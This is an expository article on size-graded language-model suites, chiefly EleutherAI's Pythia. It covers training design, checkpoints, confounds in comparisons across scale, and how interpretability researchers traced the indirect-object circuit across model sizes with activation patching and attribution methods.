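# Model Suites with Graded Sizes for Interpretability Across Scale

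## What a size-graded model suite is for

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. Most of its detailed findings concern small language models, because experiments on them take little compute. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are far larger, and their developers mostly keep the weights private. A size-graded model suite is a set of language models that a developer releases in a range of sizes, keeping much of the rest of the design the same. Researchers can use one to test whether a mechanism found in a model of 160 million parameters also exists in one of 7 billion, and whether it formed at the same point in training.

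A model family is any set of models of different sizes under one name. A controlled suite is a model family whose sizes share their data, data order and training recipe, so that size is the main planned difference. The standard example is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, whose eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) prioritized consistency between sizes over the best performance at each size. Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are families in the looser sense, and what changes between their sizes varies from release to release.

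### One sentence inside a model

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It became a standard test case after Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does it.

A language model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A program called the tokenizer does the cutting. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden size, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens into the current one: a head working at the final word, "to", can fetch something from "Mary". Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector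 of each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to what is already there, so a token's vector after a layer is

vector before the layer + sum of the heads' outputs + the MLP's output.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding, or readout, converts the vector at "to" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The usual measure of success on the example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to their logit difference, so this average corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

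Parameters are the numbers inside all these parts that training adjusts. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads and a hidden size of 768. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 32 heads and a hidden size of 4,096. A researcher who has found the important head among the 144 in the smaller model must therefore look for its counterpart among the 1,024 in the larger one. The head's number doesn't help, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

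At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one step, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers examine the model at different points in training.

### The tools

Ablation removes a component's output and measures what the model loses. The crude version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, since later parts of the network may depend on the component's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names, which keeps information about the grammar but removes information about who gave what to whom.

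Activation patching is more selective. It needs two prompts and three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) sets it out for non-experts. On the running example, a researcher would:

1. run the original sentence, which should yield "Mary", and save the internal activations;
2. run a corrupted sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should yield "John";
3. run the corrupted sentence again with one activation overwritten by its saved value.

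If the output swings back toward "Mary", that activation was enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted activation into the original run and tests whether the clean one was necessary. The two can give different results when either of two heads could do the job alone, because corrupting one then changes little. Wang and colleagues found "backup name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the right name to the output only when the regular heads are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups restore about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Noising could therefore miss a mechanism in a larger model that has more backups for it.

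A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on one task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) test a candidate circuit by feeding corrupted activations to everything outside it and checking that the model still favours "Mary". They accept the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance. The GPT-2 small circuit has 26 attention heads, which find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

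A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. In the running example, it might predict from the vector at "to" whether the recipient is the first or second name. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Tigges and colleagues therefore rate circuits, which are tested causally, as stronger evidence.

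The last tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a fixed direction, and nearly all the coefficients *a* are zero on any given token. A direction together with its coefficient is a latent. Ideally, each latent matches something a person can name, such as "this name has already occurred". Training balances reconstruction error against a penalty on using many latents. Width, *m* in the formula, is the number of latents in the dictionary. L0 is the average number active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. The expansion factor is the width divided by the hidden size of the model under study, so a dictionary of 24,576 latents has an expansion factor of 32 on Pythia-160M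 and 6 on Pythia-6.9B. Two methods related to the SAE are the transcoder, which imitates what an MLP layer computes, and the crosscoder, which is one dictionary fitted jointly to several layers, checkpoints or models.

### Size and its rivals

A claim that a larger model has the same mechanism as a smaller one depends on what "same" means. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five senses. Components in two models may perform the same function, form at the same time in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. He regards only the shared function as strictly necessary. A study can therefore report, without contradiction, that components in two models match in function but not in depth.

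Comparing models of different sizes follows the logic of a controlled experiment. A difference between a small model and a large one reflects size, everything else that differs between them, and chance. Each of the following can be mistaken for an effect of size.

- The sizes learned from different data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied how often pairs of adjacent tokens recurred in the training text. More repetition gave stronger induction heads, which look back to an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A large model with a more repetitive diet would have stronger ones for that reason alone.

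- The data were the same but the training order, the exact sequence of the text, was not. At step 50,000 one model may have met far more computer code than its sibling, and a head that handles code may exist in only one of them.

- The tokenizers differ. If one model receives "Mary" as a single token and the other as two pieces, they face different tasks. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 and kept only sentences whose names were single tokens.

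- Training length differs relative to size. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter at 160 million parameters and 43 at 6.9 billion. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the smaller Pythia runs and saw accuracy drop between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million, most of all in the smallest models. Someone who looks only at final checkpoints could take that late decline for an ability that small models never had.

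- The architecture changes with size. In Venkatesh's test a single ablation did at least 80 per cent of the possible damage on the indirect-object task in each Qwen2.5 model, against two to five ablations in Pythia. He credits Qwen's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, though he grants that data, tokenizer and recipe differ too. A family that used this design only in its large sizes might seem to grow simpler with scale.

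- The developer made the small model by distillation, training it to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. It may then differ from its larger relatives because of how it learned. The imitation can also hide a real effect of size.

- The seed, the random number that fixes a run's starting weights, differs. Trott measured heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes. In the 14-million-parameter model they tended to settle in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. With one run per size, such scatter looks like a trend.

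Commercial model families add post-training, which turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant, and this training too can vary between sizes.

Researchers often choose Pythia to rule out these rival explanations, but its models differ in more than parameter count. The learning rate falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, and depth does not rise steadily, since the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion one has 16. The 1-billion model is also the only one trained in a different number format, bfloat16, which was adopted after its loss spiked late in the original run. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves it out of every comparison between sizes, partly for that reason. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that Pythia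 models vary "only in parameter count" and so isolate the effect of scale. In practice, models of different sizes can also differ in depth, hidden size, head count and the settings that developers adjust to suit them.

Two further problems can come from the researcher's choices. A model may be too weak for the task, so that its odd circuit reflects failure more than a different way of doing the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) flags Pythia-70M for this reason, since its accuracy ranged from 30 to 67 per cent while the four larger models reached at least 92.9 per cent. The choice of metric and corruption method can also change which components seem to matter, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found.

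### Across sizes and across checkpoints

A suite with checkpoints lets researchers compare models by both size and training time. By comparing models of different sizes after the same amount of training, they can see whether each model has a given mechanism, how many components it uses and how deep in the network it is. This comparison can't show whether a missing mechanism would form later in training. For example, an attention head missing from a small model at step 2,000 may be present by step 5,000.

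Checkpoints come from a single training run, so they share an architecture, tokenizer and seed. Comparing them is therefore cleaner than comparing models of different sizes, although the learning rate and the text change during training. Checkpoints also show the order of events. Tigges and colleagues saw name-mover heads appear during or just before the rise in performance on the indirect-object task, as one would expect if those heads produce the behaviour. We cannot tell from one run whether a model of another size would follow the same schedule.

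Comparing when a mechanism forms in models of two sizes requires data across both model size and training time, and a choice of how to measure training progress. Two models that have seen the same number of tokens may differ in loss or in the computing power they have used. Steps and tokens can also give different results. Aoyama and colleagues found that with larger batches, induction heads form at an earlier step but after more tokens. Batch size and context length predicted the timing, and model size added nothing significant between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. If the small models had been trained on smaller batches, as is common practice, measuring in steps would have shown an apparent effect of model size that was caused by batch size.

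The date at which a mechanism seems to appear also depends on how it is measured. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the vector that Pythia-1B produces at step 1,000 for "The keys to the cabinet". The vector favours the wrong verb, "is", when decoded with the model's readout from that step, but favours "are" when decoded with the readout from the end of training. Linear probes can likewise recover the answer from hidden states before the model's output shows it, so a study that relies on outputs may date the mechanism too late.

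### Two opposite errors

Finding the same mechanism at every size in a controlled suite supports the claim that size makes little difference for models built and trained that way. Showing that the mechanism is universal among transformers requires a suite built or trained differently. For example, if every Pythia size had name-mover heads, the cause could be something the sizes share: one collection of English text, one tokenizer, or one layer design, in which attention and MLP run in parallel. Biderman and colleagues kept that design at every size for consistency, although the usual advice was against it below 6 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, which come from Pythia alone.

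The opposite error is to call a mechanism size-dependent when the models differ in too much besides size. In Venkatesh's experiments, the most important head for the indirect-object task is in layer 23 of Qwen2.5-0.5B but in layer 0 of the 1.5B and 7B models, which he interprets as a threshold. He may be right, but the evidence is one training run of each of three models that also differ in depth and head count, and Trott's results show that a head's position can change with the seed alone. Repeated runs at each size would help settle the question. Van der Wal and colleagues have released ten runs per size for Pythia, but only up to 410 million parameters because of the cost of training.

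## Pythia: eight sizes trained on the same data in the same order

EleutherAI built Pythia because its researchers could find no existing family of language models fit for controlled experiments on scale and training. Biderman and colleagues set three requirements for such a suite:

- Public access: anyone can download the models, and the training data are public too.
- Training provenance: every model learns from the data in the same order, and a researcher can work out exactly which text preceded each checkpoint.
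- Consistency across scale: the sizes span several orders of magnitude and share design decisions that stay close to common practice for large models.

They checked six earlier families against this list, and none met every requirement. Meta had not published the training data for its OPT models. When a training run of BLOOM, a multilingual family, diverged, its developers rewound the run and skipped the text that had caused the problem, so the training data differs slightly between sizes, and these differences are undocumented. EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models differ from one another in architecture, tokenizer and training order, although researchers often treated them as one suite.

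### The training runs

The training text is the Pile, an 825-gibibyte English collection that EleutherAI had assembled from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles and computer code. EleutherAI trained each of the eight sizes twice, once on the Pile as it stands and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents, so the suite contains 16 models. Every run takes 143,000 steps, and every step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

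1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step

2,097,152 × 143,000 = 299,892,736,000 tokens per run

The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models never reach the last tenth of it. The deduplicated copy has only 207 billion, so models trained on it finish their first pass near step 98,700 and spend the remaining 44,300 steps on a second. After about step 98,700, comparing a standard model with its deduplicated counterpart mixes the effect of removing duplicates with the effect of repeating the data. Biderman and colleagues intended researchers to be able to compare checkpoints from just before and just after the second pass begins. On benchmarks, they found no clear benefit from deduplication and no harm from the second pass.

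Pythia uses the same batch size for every model. Developers usually train small models with small batches because they expect large batches to cause convergence problems. Pythia's batch is four to eight times the norm for models under 1 billion parameters, but Biderman and colleagues saw no such problems. Since each training step uses the same number of tokens for every model, the batch-size effect that Aoyama and colleagues found can't distort comparisons of timing.

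Each model has 154 checkpoints: the random starting weights at step 0, ten at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and 143 at every thousandth step after that. EleutherAI also publishes the tokenized, shuffled text and a script that rebuilds any batch. According to a March 2024 copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, a researcher downloads the shuffled files, merges them and gives the script a first and a last step. The script outputs an array with one row per sequence. Each row has 2,049 token numbers, one more than the model's input length, because the targets are the inputs shifted by one place. Someone who sees an attention head appear between steps 4,000 and 5,000 can therefore list the 1,024,000 sequences the model trained on between those steps.

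Early Pythia studies may have used a different version of the models from the current one, so it helps to check. The first release used 4-million-token batches at 160M, 410M and 1.4B, and its learning rate decayed to zero in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value in the others. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite and replaced the public models on 31 March 2023. The old models are still available with "v0" in their names. At the three sizes with larger batches, the v0 checkpoint labelled step 1,000 is really step 500, by which point the model had trained on as many tokens as the other models had at step 1,000. EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark scores between the versions.

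### What changes between the sizes

The parameter counts below come from the model card for the largest size, EleutherAI's *pythia-12b*. The last column is the 299.9 billion training tokens divided by the total parameter count.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Excluding embeddings (millions) | Layers | Hidden size | Heads per layer | Dimensions per head | Learning rate (×10⁻⁴) | Tokens per parameter |
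|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 70.4 | 18.9 | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 10.0 | 4,258 |
| 160M | 162.3 | 85.1 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 6.0 | 1,848 |
| 410M | 405.3 | 302.3 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 3.0 | 740 |
| 1B | 1,011.8 | 805.7 | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 3.0 | 296 |
| 1.4B | 1,414.6 | 1,208.6 | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 2.0 | 212 |
| 2.8B | 2,775.2 | 2,517.7 | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1.6 | 108 |
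| 6.9B | 6,857.3 | 6,444.2 | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1.2 | 43.7 |
| 12B | 11,846.1 | 11,327.0 | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1.2 | 25.3 |

Depth dips at 1B, so a plot of some property against parameter count also reflects uneven changes in depth. Head size is uneven too. The number of dimensions per head limits how much a head can read and write at one token, and the 1B model's heads, with 256 dimensions each, are much larger than those of its neighbours. The 1B model also has fewer heads, 128 in total compared with 384 in both the 410M and 1.4B models. A study that ablates one head at a time, or counts the heads in a circuit, could find the 1B model more concentrated only because its heads are fewer and larger.

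Some pairs make cleaner comparisons than the full series. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, so they differ structurally mainly in hidden size, which doubles. The 2.8B and 6.9B models likewise both have 32 layers with 32 heads per layer. The best pair for studying depth is 1B and 1.4B, which have the same hidden size but also differ in number of heads.

The learning rate differs within each of these pairs. The paper, the model card and the README agree on the rate for each size. The only neighbouring sizes that share a rate are 410M and 1B, and 6.9B and 12B. For every size, the rate rises over the first 1 per cent of steps to the value in the table, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value.

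Tokens per parameter vary most of all, by a factor of about 170. By step 1,000, Pythia-70M has had about 30 tokens per parameter, more than Pythia-12B gets in its whole run. The 70M model reaches the 12B model's final ratio near step 850, where no checkpoint exists and the learning rate is still rising. Models at the same step are therefore not at the same stage of training, and the suite's checkpoints don't allow a full correction for this.

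The effect appears in the paper's scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Between step 93,000 and the end of training, accuracy fell from 21.4 to 18.5 per cent at 70M and from 36.8 to 32.8 per cent at 160M, but rose from 68.4 to 70.5 per cent at 12B. The second epoch can't explain the declines, because these are the standard models, which never repeat the data. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute such late declines to saturation, a mismatch between a small model's few hidden dimensions and the high rank of its output matrix.

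Tokens per parameter are a poor measure of progress early in training, however. In the models from 14M to 410M that van der Wal and colleagues studied, accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 at every size, although tokens per parameter at that step differ about thirtyfold. The early milestones seem to depend on the amount of text, while the late decline seems to depend more on the amount of text relative to model size, so a careful comparison would report both.

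A Pythia model's size can be counted with or without its embedding and readout tables, which hold one vector per vocabulary entry. These tables make up 73 per cent of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 4 per cent in Pythia-12B, and Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out. The largest model is then about 600 times the size of the smallest. Many models use one table for both purposes, but Pythia keeps them separate because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

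### The original case studies

Biderman and colleagues used the suite for three experiments that depend on knowing the training order.

The first experiment in the Pythia paper tested how changing pronouns in the training data affected gender bias. It resumed training the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7 per cent) before the end, using the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. A longer run for the 1.4B model covered the last 63 billion tokens (21 per cent). Because everything else stayed fixed, a difference from the original model could be attributed to the pronouns.

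They measured bias with modified WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. In their version of WinoBias, a model chooses which pronoun fits an occupation, and a score of 0.5 means no preference for the stereotype. On CrowS-Pairs, they counted how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version of a sentence than to a less stereotyped one. The swap reduced bias at every size they tested, with larger effects in larger models. On WinoBias, the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites, while accuracy on LAMBADA barely changed.

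By the paper's token counts, both interventions began after the second epoch had started, so the models had already trained on the same documents with the original pronouns. The experiment therefore shows how far late training can override earlier training, but not what a model would learn from a balanced corpus. The benchmarks are also noisy. Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the swings in CrowS-Pairs scores over training were real, and van der Wal and colleagues later suspected that the large variation they saw between seeds came from unreliable bias tests.

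The memorization study began with a hypothesis. If a transformer gradually works new information into its representations, text from late in training should be easier to extract word for word, because the model has had less time to absorb it. The test was strict: a sequence counted as memorized if its first 32 tokens led the model to produce the next 32 exactly. Biderman and colleagues ran this on every sequence in the training data, in training order, and counted the memorized sequences in each group of 512. If order made no difference, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern of independent events that occur at a constant average rate λ:

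P(*n* memorized sequences in a group) = λⁿe^(−λ) / *n*!

The Poisson distribution fitted extremely well in the 12B model, both with and without deduplication, and the authors concluded that training order has little effect on memorization. A developer therefore can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the start or end of training. The authors still suggest putting it first, so that developers can detect memorization early enough to stop the run. They judged the fit from a plot of observed against expected quantiles. A slow drift in the memorization rate would widen the distribution only a little, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect of order than against a small one.

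The last experiment tested when in training, and at what model size, accuracy starts to depend on how often the relevant terms appear in the training data. One task was arithmetic, with prompts of the form "What is 24 times 18?". For each first number from 0 to 99, the team compared average accuracy with how often that number had appeared in the training data up to the checkpoint being tested. The other task was TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, for which they counted appearances of the entities in each question and answer. They reported a "phase change" after step 65,000, when models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to show a correlation between frequency and accuracy that was absent earlier and largely absent in smaller models.

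The paper's own figures for multiplication suggest a more gradual change. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of first numbers, with four worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Step 13,000 | Step 39,000 | Step 65,000 | Step 91,000 | Step 117,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
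| 1B | 7.8 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| 2.8B | 12.6 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 66.0 |
| 12B | 13.2 | 29.0 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 75.6 |

The contrast between sizes is clear, but at 2.8B and 12B the gap had already more than doubled by step 39,000. The measurements, taken every 26,000 steps, are too far apart to date a sudden change precisely. The size effect also has a simpler possible explanation than a new dependence on frequency. Models below 1 billion parameters answered few of these problems correctly, and a model that fails on nearly every number can't do much better on common numbers than on rare ones. Common numbers are probably also easier to multiply, since many are small or round.

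### PolyPythias: repeating the small sizes

Biderman and colleagues trained each model in the 2023 suite only once per dataset. They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars in computing and decided against repeats. In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues repeated the training for models of 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M. EleutherAI had added the two smallest sizes in November 2023 at researchers' request. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine further seeds at each size on the standard Pile, for a total of 45 new runs and about 7,000 new checkpoints.

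In PolyPythias, a new seed changes both the starting weights and the batches. EleutherAI's training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so two seeds produce different sequences, not just the same sequences in a different order. When results vary between seeds, a researcher can't tell from PolyPythias alone whether the starting weights or the data caused the difference.

Average accuracy barely depended on the seed. Individual answers were less stable. The team measured agreement between each run and the original seed with Cohen's kappa:

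κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, possibly because all the models started by picking the same wrong answers, and settled near 0.5 from step 10,000. Two runs with almost the same score can choose different answers on many questions. Interpretability findings based on a handful of prompts in one run are likely to vary similarly between runs.

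The team also trained probes for seven language tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and recognizing names, and tracked their scores over the models' training. The curves for different sizes correlated at 0.94 or higher, and van der Wal and colleagues conclude that trends in small models reliably predict those in larger ones. Some of that correlation is expected, since any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate. The conclusion is also based only on models with 410M parameters or fewer.

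Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, were clear outliers. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and their training loss spiked. To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers computed statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their norms and variance, and fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in one direction. The two outliers departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy dropped, and later returned to an earlier state.

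The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to the 31M, 70M or 160M runs and applied it to the 410M runs. The resulting state counts explained at least 96 per cent of the variance in final accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because there are only ten 410M runs and the fit mostly has to separate two bad ones from eight good ones. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict reliably, which is too late to save much computing by stopping a bad run.

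Comparisons between sizes are less certain when they include models that PolyPythias did not repeat, because any of those models could also be an outlier. Two of the ten runs at 410M went wrong and none of the forty smaller ones did, which might mean that instability grows with size or might be luck. From 1B upward, a researcher can check a surprising result only against the deduplicated twin and the v0 model, and these checks are partial because each model also differs in data or settings.

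### Why researchers still use a suite from 2023

Pythia remains a common choice in 2026. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, and work by Venkatesh, He and colleagues all used it this year. Pythia-12B had 133,722 downloads in the month to late July 2026, according to its model card, although many of those may have been automated.

Pythia is attractive mainly because it combines a reconstructible training order, a wide range of sizes and frequent checkpoints. Its age also lets researchers check new methods against earlier findings on the same weights, such as the circuits that Tigges and colleagues traced. The licence permits almost any use, and the smaller models run on modest hardware. The models had no post-training, so whatever a researcher finds in them came from pretraining.

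The same features limit what researchers can learn from the suite. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, almost all English, while current open models are trained on trillions of tokens in many languages. Its sequences stop at 2,048 tokens, so it can't be used to study how a model handles a long document. EleutherAI warns that Pythia-12B will not respond to prompts as ChatGPT does, because it was not trained to follow instructions. The suite therefore lacks mechanisms that arise in post-training, such as those behind refusals.

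The models' limited ability is the tighter constraint. Without worked examples, Pythia-12B answers 31.8 per cent of questions correctly on the harder portion of ARC, a set of school science questions. On LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension with four options per question, it scores 22.4 per cent, about what guessing would give, and none of the smaller sizes does meaningfully better. Researchers can't look for the circuit behind an ability the model lacks, which is one reason so much work on Pythia uses simple tasks such as indirect object identification.

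## Following one circuit through Pythia's sizes

Wang and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit in one fully trained model, GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues asked whether such a result still holds in a larger model, or in the same model after more training. Pythia's controlled sizes and frequent checkpoints suited both questions. The team measured task performance in every size from 70M to 12B. They then searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of the six sizes from 70M to 2.8B, leaving out the two largest models because of the computation required.

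### Four easy tasks

The tasks had to be simple enough for small models. Other researchers had already studied the mechanisms behind these tasks in other models, so Tigges and colleagues knew roughly what to look for.

| Task | Example prompt | Right answer | Corrupted version | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary, not John | Mary gives the drink | 70 |
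| Gendered pronouns | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he, not she | A woman's name replaces Paul | 70 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any ending from 33 to 99 | 1701 replaces 1732 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are, not is | The key on the cabinet | 200 |

For the indirect-object and pronoun tasks, the score is the logit difference. The other two tasks have several right answers, so their score is the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. In the greater-than example, a model that puts 60 per cent of its probability on the endings 33 to 99 and 20 per cent on 00 to 32 scores 0.4.

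By the end of training, every model except Pythia-70M reached about the same score on each task, so a gap in skill is unlikely to explain why a larger model's circuit looks different. Larger models didn't always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how quickly the necessary heads can form. The learning rate may also contribute, since the two largest models use the lowest rate in the suite, a fifth of the 160M model's.

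### How the search works

The search treats the model as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an edge runs from every component to every later one, because each component's input is the sum of the earlier components' outputs. GPT-2 small, which has as many layers and heads as Pythia-160M, has 32,491 edges. Activation patching would need a separate run for each edge in every search, and four tasks, six sizes and 154 checkpoints make almost 3,700 searches.

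Tigges and colleagues therefore estimated each edge's importance. The basic method, edge attribution patching, scores the edge from component *u* to component *v* as

score = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*L*

Here *z*ᵤ is the output of *u* on the original prompt and *z*′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. *L* is the task score with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥ*L* is the gradient of *L* with respect to the input of *v*. The first factor is how much the signal along the edge would change, and the second is how strongly *L* responds to changes in the input of *v*. Scoring every edge in the model takes one run on the corrupted prompt, plus one forward and one backward run on the original.

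The estimate assumes that the effect of a change is linear, which it often isn't. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plotted such estimates against the results of real patching and found only a weak fit (R² = 0.27). The estimate is worst when the gradient is near zero at the original prompt, because the edge then gets a score near zero even if corrupting it would change the answer.

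In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) dealt with this by taking the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averaging. They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

score = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*L*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)), for *k* = 1 to *m*

The vectors *x* and *x*′ are the token embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, so the intermediate points are blends of the two that don't correspond to any real sentence. Five points were enough, and the number of runs doesn't depend on how many edges the model has.

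With the scores in hand, Tigges and colleagues searched for each circuit as follows:

1. Set a range of possible circuit sizes, from 1 edge to 5 per cent of the model's edges.
2. Pick the size in the middle of the range and build a circuit greedily from the edges with the highest absolute scores. Edges that push towards the wrong answer count too.
3. Run the original prompts with corrupted activations on every edge outside the circuit.
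4. If the circuit keeps at least 80 per cent of the full model's score, continue in the lower half of the range. Otherwise continue in the upper half.
5. Repeat until one size remains.

For a graph like GPT-2 small's, the range goes up to about 1,620 edges, and the bisection needs about 11 tests. It finds the smallest passing circuit only if adding edges never lowers the score. Some edges do lower it, so the reported sizes are approximate.

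The 80 per cent test matters because a circuit can share most of its components with a known reference circuit and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found this when they compared circuit-finding methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG circuits reproduced the behaviour as well as or better than circuits from the basic method, though real patching sometimes did better than EAP-IG.

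### Heads change, the algorithm stays

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training (about step 1,000), and the ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. Successor heads, which make the next item in a sequence more likely (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), appeared at about the same time and contribute to that task. Name-mover heads, which the indirect-object task depends on, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues think models of different sizes may develop similarly because they share training data. They reason that if models learn the most frequently useful skills first, models trained on the same text should learn them in the same order.

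The agreement is looser than it sounds. After step 512, Pythia's checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so the name-mover window covers only four of them. A head that forms at the end of the window has had four times as much training as one that forms at the start.

Within a single model, however, the heads responsible for a behaviour could change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. Similarly, the main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost that behaviour late in training as head 0 of layer 11 grew stronger at it.

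To find out whether the overall algorithm changed along with the heads, the team first took apart the finished 160M model's indirect-object circuit by hand. On the John and Mary sentence it works in three steps:

1. Induction heads pick up that "John" has already occurred. In other sizes, duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the same word, help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) use that signal to steer the name movers away from "John".
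3. Name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads push down "John", the name that occurs more often.

Copy-suppression heads had hurt performance in GPT-2 small, where they pushed down the right name. In Pythia they help.

Tigges and colleagues then scored each step. They used path patching, which changes a head's output only along its route to chosen later components, and divided the effect of the heads that fit the step's role by the effect of all heads that could act at that point. For example, if all the heads that feed the name movers shift the logit difference by 2.0, and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.2 of that, the step scores 60 per cent. They computed the scores at every checkpoint of the 160M model after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints for the other sizes up to 2.8B. The scores stayed roughly level through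 training, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step.

At a score of 50 per cent, half the effect comes from heads that nobody has classified. The tests for the roles also differ in strictness. S-inhibition heads had to pass a three-part test of how they influence the name movers, whereas a head qualified for the first step by having an above-average induction or duplicate-token score. The result is therefore good evidence that the known algorithm produces much of the effect at each size, but weaker evidence that no other mechanism contributes much.

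### Same head, same type of head, same algorithm

Claims that a mechanism carries over can mean three things, and the evidence for them is unequal.

- **Same head:** one particular head does the job throughout. The 160M model rules this out even within a single training run. Between sizes the claim has little meaning, since head numbers are arbitrary.
- **Same type of head:** both models contain heads that pass the same functional test. Tigges and colleagues found name-mover, copy-suppression and S-inhibition heads in the circuit at every size from 160M to 2.8B. The exception is the duplicate-token heads, which the 160M circuit lacks.
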